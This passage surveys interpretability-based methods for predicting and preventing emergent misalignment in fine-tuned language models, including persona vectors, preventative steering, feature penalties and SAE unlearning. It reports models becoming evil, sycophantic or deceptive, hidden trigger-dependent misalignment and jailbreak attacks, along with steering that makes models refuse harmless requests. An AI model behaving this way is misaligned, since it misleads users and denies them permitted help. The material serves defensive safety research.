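The method needs only the name of a trait and a short description of it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) concentrates on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The team also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The procedure has four steps:

1. An automated pipeline turns the description into opposing instructions, for example to be evil and to be helpful.
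2. The model answers the same set of questions under both instructions.
3. A second language model grades the answers. The researchers keep only the questions where the first instruction produced the trait and the second did not.
4. They subtract one group's average activation from the other's, as Nghiem and colleagues did for their seven traits, but they average over all the tokens of the answers instead of reading only the last token of the input.

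Chen and colleagues tested the vectors by using them to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the "hallucination" vector made them invent information. The strength of a vector's activity on the prompt, before the model had written anything, also predicted how much of the trait the answer would show.

Step 3 limits which traits the method can handle, because a model that never shows a trait, whatever the instruction, gives no answers to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract a direction for some traits, but that the direction could be transferred from a related fine-tuned version of the model. A direction can remain usable through much further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early checkpoints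 of two open models, OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B, and most of these vectors still steered the finished chat models.

### Movement along the vector during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues built datasets to bring out evil, sycophancy or hallucination and fine-tuned the two models on them. Some of the data looked fairly harmless, but training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems, for instance, made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to making things up. For each trained model, the researchers measured how far the average activation had moved along a trait's vector and how strongly the model now showed that trait. The two measurements were strongly correlated. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a later study that builds on the mathematics result, also notes this correlation.

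Despite the correlation, a single vector is not a dependable alarm. In Nghiem and colleagues' comparison of checkpoint monitors, the "evil" vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The direction of movement can also depend on the prompts. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of unrelated questions after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. On the first set of prompts, LoRA moved the chat model towards the misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moved it away. On a second set, both moved it away, but full fine-tuning moved it further. An auditor should therefore compare a run with other runs on the same prompts, rather than treat any movement above zero as a sign of danger.

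### Screening the training data

To predict the movement before training, Chen and colleagues compare each training answer with what the model would have written anyway. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$ and the original model's own answer $y'$, the *projection difference* is

$$P(x, y) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \big[\mathbf{a}(x, y) - \mathbf{a}(x, y')\big]$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the persona vector and $\mathbf{a}$ is the average activation over the answer.

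In an example with invented numbers, a user shares a mediocre short story. The training answer calls it a masterpiece and scores 9 along the sycophancy vector, while the model's own polite answer scores 4. The difference is 5, so training on this example should push the model towards flattery. Another user asks for a wedding toast. The training answer again scores 9, but so does the toast the model would have written, so the difference is 0. The two examples would look equally risky if we compared only the training answers' scores.

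The score predicted well which of the constructed datasets would cause which trait. The team then used it to score examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and fine-tuned models separately on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples and a random sample. The highest-scoring examples produced the most of each trait, and the lowest-scoring ones usually produced less than the random sample. The pattern held after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples would have been hard for a human reader to spot. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination.

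Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, explain mathematically what the score leaves out. An *influence function* estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. After one common simplification, the influence of an example on a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$I(x, y) \approx \mathbf{v}^{\top} M\, \nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\mathcal{L}(x, y)$$

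Here $\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The matrix $M$ describes how a weight update on the training prompt affects the activation on a test prompt. Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix, and the gradient with the difference between the two answers' activations, gives the projection difference. This shortcut therefore drops the term that connects the training prompt to the situations where the trait later appears.

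This probably explains the pattern in their experiments. They took four datasets in which half the examples were bad, ranked the examples by several methods, removed the worst and retrained the model. For bad medical advice and offensive opinions, projection methods did better than standard influence functions at removing the "evil" trait. For wrong mathematics answers, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. An even simpler score, which omits the model's own answer, sometimes failed entirely. Developers most need help with the mathematics data, since few people would expect wrong answers to make a model evil.

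Projection's advantage over influence functions is speed. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference, 57 seconds with the simpler score and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, which also need a preparatory calculation that takes a lot of compute. The projection difference takes longer than the simpler score mostly because the model has to generate its own answers. *DataShield* (2026), which screens for data that makes a model too compliant, avoids this step by using the activation at the prompt's last token instead.

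Kowal and colleagues also found that a small part of a dataset can cause most of the harm. Training on the full insecure-code mixture gave an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, but training only on the highest-ranked examples gave scores about ten times as high. In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a raw text predictor, on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5% of the data, as ranked by the simpler score, gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The simpler score can therefore be good enough for ordinary conversations, although this dataset had little harm to remove.

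### Forecasting without a trait in mind

Persona vectors cover only the traits that someone thought to describe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried instead to predict which features in a whole dictionary would change. Their method relies on *in-context learning*, the ability of a language model to imitate examples placed in its prompt. The researchers read the features on a question alone, then again with a few training answers placed before it, and list the features that differ most:

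$$D_N = \text{the } N \text{ features } j \text{ with the largest } \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\big(f_j(x) - f_j(\text{examples}, x)\big)^2\big]$$

They compared this list with the features that changed when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a set of 817 mathematics problems. Of the 100 features with the largest predicted change, 57 were among the 100 with the largest actual change. The overlap was 62 for a programming dataset and 57 for one about health. Two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average, even with a dictionary of only 16,000 features.

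To predict side effects, the team measured how strongly the listed features respond to other subjects, such as law or engineering. This score correlated at more than 0.7 with the actual change in the model's test results on those subjects. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the team calculated it only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. The forecast failed for reinforcement learning, which has no supplied answers to put in the prompt. There, the predicted features overlapped much less with the features that actually changed. When the team used the features that actually changed instead, the correlation became strong again.

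These tests covered only ability. To predict a change in character, a developer could put examples of suspicious data in the prompt and look for features such as the toxic persona from the GPT-4o study. As with any ranking of features by size of change, the developer would still need to test the features by steering the model with them.

Another forecast uses the training loss. Drake and Eberstadt added a little of the misalignment direction to the original model's activations and measured how much easier the training answers became to predict. The slope of the loss was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. A small shift toward misalignment thus helps a model fit insecure code, as Wang and colleagues also saw with the toxic-persona feature. The measure correctly ranked four harmful datasets by the rate of misalignment they produced, although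 a random ranking would be correct one time in 24. Drake and Eberstadt also cite Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who found that emergent misalignment depends on how close the relevant features lie to each other. This suggests filtering out the training examples whose features lie closest to toxic ones.

Once a model has been through fine-tuning, a test on the subject of the training data can predict its behaviour elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. They found an approximately straight line between the two rates after a *probit* transformation, which converts each rate into a position on the bell curve:

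$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then give them to about 16% of questions on home repairs. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the prediction for home repairs would rise to about 31%. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. A line fitted to four of the models explained a median of 94% of the variance in the fifth model's behaviour for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice.

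### Preventative steering

Screening removes bad examples. *Preventative steering* lets the developer keep them. During fine-tuning, the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations at every step:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. When training ends, the developer stops adding the vector and uses the model normally.

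Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine because it makes a model more evil during fine-tuning to keep it from becoming evil afterwards. Chen and colleagues' explanation starts from the pressure that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-4o, where fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a bad character because that character makes those answers more likely. If the added vector already supplies the character, fine-tuning no longer pushes the weights to produce it. Removing the vector afterwards then removes the only source of the trait.

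The table shows a simplified case with invented numbers. The original model has a reading of 1 along the "evil" direction. The model predicts the harmful training answers best when its reading is 7, and the harmless ones best when it is 1.

| Training data | Added during training | Change the weights learn | Reading after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | +6 | 7 |
| Harmful | +4 | +2 | 3 |
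| Harmful | +6 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | −4 | +10 | 11 |
| Harmless | +4 | −4 | −3 |

Researchers have tested the predictions in the last two rows. According to the fourth row, subtracting the vector during training should make the finished model worse. Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. The rate rose in all three training runs at each size, and pushing the model in a random direction never raised it. This is the best evidence that the explanation is broadly right. It is also a warning, because most people would first try subtracting the bad trait.

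According to the prediction in the fifth row, steering during training on harmless data should push a trait below its normal level. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct medical advice and, separately, on its own answers. When they steered during training, the model's scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from above zero to about zero.

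Real training can lower the loss in more ways than by moving the model along one direction, so the arithmetic will not hold exactly. Drake and Eberstadt found that a fully fine-tuned model can learn to write insecure code without moving towards misalignment at all. After the model had learned this, adding or subtracting the misalignment direction barely changed its loss. Preventative steering has no harmful shift to counter in such a case.

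### Compared with steering after training

An alternative is to fine-tune normally and then subtract the vector whenever the model is used. Chen and colleagues found that this also reduced the traits but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preventative steering lowered those scores little or not at all.

Chen and Arditi made the comparison more demanding by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on information worth keeping, 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. They reworded each fact as 20 short conversations. Learning new facts tends to make a model hallucinate more. A true fact the model has never seen resembles an invention to it, so training on such facts may teach it a general habit of stating things it is unsure of. The researchers strengthened each kind of steering until the hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20 out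 of 100, then asked the model about the new facts in fresh wording.

| Condition | New facts answered correctly | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | – |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% | – |
| Steering after training (strength 2.0) | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Preventative steering (strength 1.25) | 79% | Almost none |

Preventative steering is clearly better here, though the model still lost about one in seven of the facts it would otherwise have learned. With steering after training, it lost more than half, probably because that steering makes the model less likely to state anything unfamiliar, true or false.

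### Where prevention fails

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad examples from each of four subjects and added the "evil" vector at strength 5. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions on the training subject. Each figure comes from a single run.

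| Training data | General, unsteered | General, steered | Same subject, unsteered | Same subject, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut general misalignment by 96.6% on average. It also stopped the model from learning much of what the advice datasets taught. That seems beneficial in this experiment because the advice was bad, but steering could interfere when a developer needs to teach a model something that overlaps with an unwanted trait, such as playing a villain in a game. The researchers found no such interference on harmless supervised tasks. The steered model learned a made-up system of arithmetic about as well as the unsteered one, and it did better on questions in Faroese (48.8% correct,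 compared with 41.6%).

The method broke down in reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised the accuracy of a smaller Qwen model from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector added at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. The model learns from its own answers in reinforcement learning, so the added vector may spoil its training material. Mathematics problems also don't reward being evil, so the vector supplied nothing useful.

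The protection also depends on the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested three models at steering strengths up to 3. Fine-tuning alone raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores at the highest steering strength. The last column gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that succeeded after training on the hallucination data, first without steering and then with it.

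| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

These results are much weaker than those of Chen and Arditi, who brought hallucination back to its normal level. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The training data also differed. The new audit relies on single runs, so it does not establish how well the method can work at its best, but it shows that a developer cannot copy the method and assume it has removed the trait.

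Steering can also have side effects, as the last column shows. Steering against hallucination changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. The models refused more of these requests, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened refusals and the steering offset that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller side effects, which went both ways. In Llama, the share of successful HarmBench requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another safety test, fell slightly. MMLU scores hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the side effects.

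Other defences avoid some of these drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by mixing 5% ordinary helpful examples into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does. This reduced general misalignment by 94.3%, and the model still learned the subject of its training data. A simpler version with randomly chosen examples did not hinder reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. Unsafe advice spread less to other subjects when they trained the last three layers, but sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

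*Inoculation prompting* works on the same principle as preventative steering but uses words. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added a sentence to the training prompts telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and left that sentence out when testing. This substantially lowered emergent misalignment in all three settings tested. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, inoculation prompting helped much less than steering but did not slow reinforcement learning.

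Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misalignment behind a trigger, so that the model behaves well on standard questions but badly on prompts that resemble its training. Preventative steering may have the same weakness, but they did not test it, and they describe it as uncommon in commercial training. A model trained with the "evil" vector switched on might misbehave when a user's prompt activates the same direction. A developer who uses preventative steering should therefore test the finished model on ordinary questions, on prompts that resemble the training data, and on prompts that bring out the trait.

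## Suppressing and strengthening features

Developers can suppress or strengthen features during fine-tuning, which changes what the model learns, or at run time, which alters its activations during use but leaves its weights unchanged. During fine-tuning, preventative steering adds an unwanted direction to the model's activations, while other methods remove the direction or penalise its use. Developers can switch these interventions off after training. In one study, penalising 20 well-chosen features during training cut emergent misalignment by 93%, but the misalignment returned when training continued. At run time, strengthening a refusal feature made a model safer but much less capable, although a 2026 method that adjusts many features at once did less damage. Attempts to make a model forget a subject through its features have mostly suppressed the knowledge without deleting it.

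### Removing directions during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The directions come from an SAE or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The method replaces every activation $\mathbf{h}$ with

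$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - V V^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

The product $V^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ measures how much of each unwanted direction the activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount. In the toy example, where flattery has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 3) contains 4.8 units of flattery. Removing them leaves (1.12, −0.84), which contains none.

The gradient passes backwards through the same formula, so it also loses its component along the unwanted directions. Training therefore doesn't push the earlier layers to strengthen those directions, and the later layers can't learn to rely on them. After training, the developer runs the model without the ablation. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, using PCA directions, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

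Ablation removes whatever amount of the direction the model produces. Subtracting a fixed amount instead made models worse in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, and a model can compensate for it by producing more of the trait. Drake and Eberstadt warn against always removing directions. They expect removal to work when a bad character is merely a shortcut to fitting the data, as with insecure code, but to backfire when the training answers are openly harmful. Their evidence that it backfires comes from experiments with subtraction, so it is weaker evidence about ablation.

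Ablation can also stop the model from learning what the developer wanted to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Since the answers were the same, the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0% across three training runs, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

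The effect also depends on where the developer intervenes. When Nadaf removed the directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention.

### Penalising chosen features

A model may need some activation of an unwanted feature for ordinary work, such as writing a villain's dialogue. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu leave such features in place and penalise only harmful changes in their strength. To find the features, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, then used activation shifts and steering, much as Wang and colleagues had with GPT-4o. They also considered features whose activation had fallen. From all the candidates, they chose only features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

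This left 20 features. Let $K^+$ be those that rose during the harmful fine-tuning and $K^-$ those that fell. When the researchers fine-tune a new copy of the model, they run the frozen original on the same text and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i^{\text{tuned}} - f_i^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i^{\text{base}} - f_i^{\text{tuned}}\big)^2\right]$$

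The average runs over the tokens of the training answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With invented numbers, a villain feature in $K^+$ whose strength rose from 0.2 in the original model to 0.8 in the new one would add 0.6² = 0.36 to the penalty. If its strength fell to 0.1 instead, it would add nothing. A refusal feature in $K^-$ that dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 would add 0.04.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned after fine-tuning. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, the rate was 21%, and hardly any answers were incoherent. With $\lambda$ at 100,000, the misalignment rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty prevented most of this incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

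The intended task in these experiments was to give bad advice, so the model had to learn one kind of bad behaviour without generalising it, and it mostly did. The researchers reused the 20 features from the financial model while fine-tuning on six subjects. With $\lambda$ at 13,000, average misalignment fell by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.1% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. In the same tests, the penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting, run-time steering or a general penalty on changes in the model's output.

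The result depends on which features are penalised. Penalising random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the features with the largest activation shifts reduced it only partly. This agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that the size of a feature's shift is a poor predictor of its effect. A penalised feature no longer gives an independent warning, which is true of any signal that a developer trains against.

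### Misalignment returns with longer training

The main BLOCK-EM results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a heavy penalty. They considered three explanations: the features had changed meaning, the later layers had learned to get around the penalty, or the model had found other directions at the same layer with the same effect.

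The evidence best supports the explanation that the misalignment returned through other, unpenalised directions at the penalised layer. Freezing the later layers did not stop it from returning, so the model did not need to change those layers to recover it. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's during generation eliminated the misalignment, which means the harmful signal was already present at that layer. A new search there found more features that could steer the model, and penalising these along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower.

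The evidence against a change of meaning is weaker, because the researchers checked only that the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which doesn't rule one out. Whatever the explanation, throughout a long run a developer would need to test the model's behaviour and perhaps search for new features.

Feature penalties might also leave hidden misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, as Dubiński and colleagues found with inoculation and two other common remedies. Those remedies did lower the rate of misbehaviour on the triggering prompts, and feature penalties may too.

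### A developer's use of the same idea

Multilingual models occasionally switch to the wrong language mid-reply. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that builds the Qwen models, describes a training loss to reduce this. It penalises, for example, Chinese-language features whenever they rise above their usual level in text that isn't Chinese. With 210,000 training examples, the share of replies that switched to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in one with 8 billion. In a separate run of the larger model with 110,000 examples, scores on seven ability tests differed from those after ordinary fine-tuning by −2.9 to +2.4 points.

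The Qwen team also used training data to strengthen features. They looked for safety-related features that their existing examples rarely or never activated. For each feature, they used a language model to write new requests and suitable answers, then kept only the requests that activated the feature. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus one of several sets of safety data.

| Safety data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
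|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 written for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% |

The examples written for target features did almost as well overall as a set 15 times as large. But the whole gain came from fewer wrong refusals, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded than with the 8,000 existing examples.

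### Steering at run time

A developer who steers at run time can adjust or remove the intervention without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up to the Claude 3 Sonnet work, was the first systematic test of steering's side effects. The team steered the model with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge scores stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range for every feature.

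Even within the safe range, the features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration increased them by only 3.9%. However, two features, for neutrality and for considering several perspectives, reduced all nine kinds of bias tested, with little loss of accuracy. In a limited comparison, changing the wording of the prompt had intended and unintended effects similar to those of steering.

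In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The team clamped candidate features to a high value, measured how this changed refusals on 250 other prompts, and picked the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect. The table shows the results at two clamp values. In a gradual attack, another model tries to lead the conversation towards a harmful answer over up to ten turns.

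| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Gradual attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused most harmless requests and scored only moderately above the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU. Its lower scores on the ability tests came from wrong answers, since the team found no refusals there. On MMLU, it chose answer C far too often.

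One explanation is that refusal features also serve other functions in the model. In a later version of the abstract, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these features may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought. But when they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, the scores sometimes fell even further. In one answer, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Much of the damage therefore probably comes from holding a single feature at a high value on every token, whatever the feature represents.

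### A better trade-off from many features

If so, smaller changes to more features might do less harm. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, took this approach in a defence called CC-Delta. They start with pairs of prompts: a harmful request on its own, and the same request inside a jailbreak. They compare the features only on the words that the two prompts share, so any difference reflects what the jailbreak does to the model's reading of the request. For each feature $i$, they calculate

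$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{f}_i^{\text{ alone}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{ jailbreak}}\big]$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength over the shared words. They discard features that change in more than 95% of pairs, as these probably reflect the template. A statistical test then picks out features that shift consistently in one direction, and the researchers rank these by the size of the typical shift relative to its spread. At run time, they move the top features back towards their values without the jailbreak:

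$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of features and $\alpha$ scales the change to their strengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger feature has an average strength of 2 on a bare request and 0.5 inside a jailbreak, while a fictional role-play feature averages 0.5 on the bare request and 3.5 inside the jailbreak. With $\alpha = 1$, the defence adds 1.5 to the danger feature and subtracts 3 from the role-play feature.

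The sum is the same for every token, so the developer can calculate it once and doesn't need to run the SAE when the model is in use. This avoids a 13- to 29-fold slowdown of the steering step. CC-Delta therefore adds a single vector, as older steering methods do, and uses the SAE to help choose a better one.

The team used five jailbreak templates to select features and tested the defence against thirteen attacks on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Some attacks reworded the request entirely, and one, PAIR, kept revising its prompt in response to the model's answers. On all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than the equivalent method without an SAE. It preserved general knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other.

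The main remaining drawback was that the models became worse at following instructions, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. Strong protection usually required tens to hundreds of features. When the researchers left out both their word matching and their statistical selection on Llama, safety remained high but usefulness collapsed, so spreading the change over many features isn't enough by itself. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, reached higher maximum safety on three of the four models, but it used more training data and has no setting to adjust afterwards.

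These results don't refute the earlier ones, because CC-Delta's usefulness score doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, which were the most obvious drawback that O'Brien and colleagues found.

Run-time steering has been less successful at repairing models already misaligned by fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10% by ablating a model's own misalignment direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards honesty after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its honesty score rose above the original model's, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned, down from 41%. The effect of ablation also depends on which model the direction comes from. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), ablating a medical model's own misalignment direction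 reduced its misalignment, but ablating a direction from an insecure-code version of the same base model increased it.

### Making a model forget

Anthropic's 2024 proposals included removing dangerous subject matter from a model entirely. To make a model unlearn a subject with SAEs, researchers find features that are active on that subject and turn them down. According to O'Brien and colleagues, an early study, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), showed that this could suppress knowledge of biology.

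The main difficulty is suppressing a model's knowledge of one subject without damaging its knowledge of related ones. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, measured this with invented authors instead of dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned four small models on questions and answers about these invented authors, then tried to make each model forget one author and remember the others. Because the authors don't exist, the models could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning.

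For each feature, the researchers subtract its average strength on the retained authors from its average strength on the target author. They select the 50 to 500 features with the largest difference $c_i$, rescale the differences so that $\tilde{c}_i$ runs from 0 to 1, and multiply each feature's strength by

$$w_i = e^{-4\tilde{c}_i}$$

The most specific feature keeps only 1.8% of its strength, while the least specific one in the selection keeps all of it. The measure of success, *selectivity*, is the increase in the loss on the target author divided by the increase on the others:

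$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The table gives the average selectivity over all layers for the smallest and largest dictionaries.

| Model | About 4,000 features | About 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million) | 2.55 | 3.48 |
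| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models most. Hatua and colleagues think this is because a larger dictionary separates the target author's features from those of the other authors. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between the most relevant features for the two groups fell from 0.90 to 0.47. This explanation fits Llama less well, because its overlap rose between 4,000 and 16,000 features even though its selectivity also rose. Dictionary size may also matter because the method replaces each activation with the SAE's reconstruction. A larger dictionary may lose less information in this step and so harm performance on the retained authors less.

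Selectivity also doesn't measure how much the model has forgotten. If the loss rises by 0.6 on the target author and 0.1 on the others, the ratio is 6. The ratio is also 6 if the loss rises by only 0.06 and 0.01, but the model might then still answer nearly every question about the target author.

Even a large increase would not prove that the knowledge was gone. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the SAE can still access it. Hatua and colleagues state that their results do not establish certified deletion or rule out recovering the information through adversarial prompts. Some of the knowledge may also lie outside the dictionary, as did the traces of memorised documents that detectors found in the reconstruction residual.

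A 2025 variant, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, suppresses features only under certain conditions. This should spare unrelated text, but it still leaves the weights unchanged. Other methods aim for persistent unlearning, including *CRISP* (2025) and one that uses SAE features to guide updates to the weights.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a misaligned model's weights after training, and none removed the misaligned tendency. In the clearest case, about 97% of the harmful signal formed again within the directions that the edit had cleared. Although the experiment tested behaviour rather than knowledge, it shows why a developer should try to recover whatever an edit was meant to delete.

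### Why a good detector can be a poor handle

Researchers usually find a feature by looking at the text that activates it, then steer with it in the hope that it controls the matching behaviour. The SAE uses different numbers for these two jobs. The encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ determine when the feature is active, while steering adds the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. For a small change of $s$ units, the effect on some later quantity $q$, such as the model's tendency to refuse, is approximately

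$$\Delta q \approx s\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,q \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

The gradient depends on how the later layers use the activation, which isn't part of the SAE's training objective. Suppose a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) detects harmful requests perfectly, but the later layers compute the refusal score from the activation's component along (0.8, −0.6). Adding one unit of the feature changes the refusal score by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the feature can be used to detect harmful requests but not to change how often the model refuses them.

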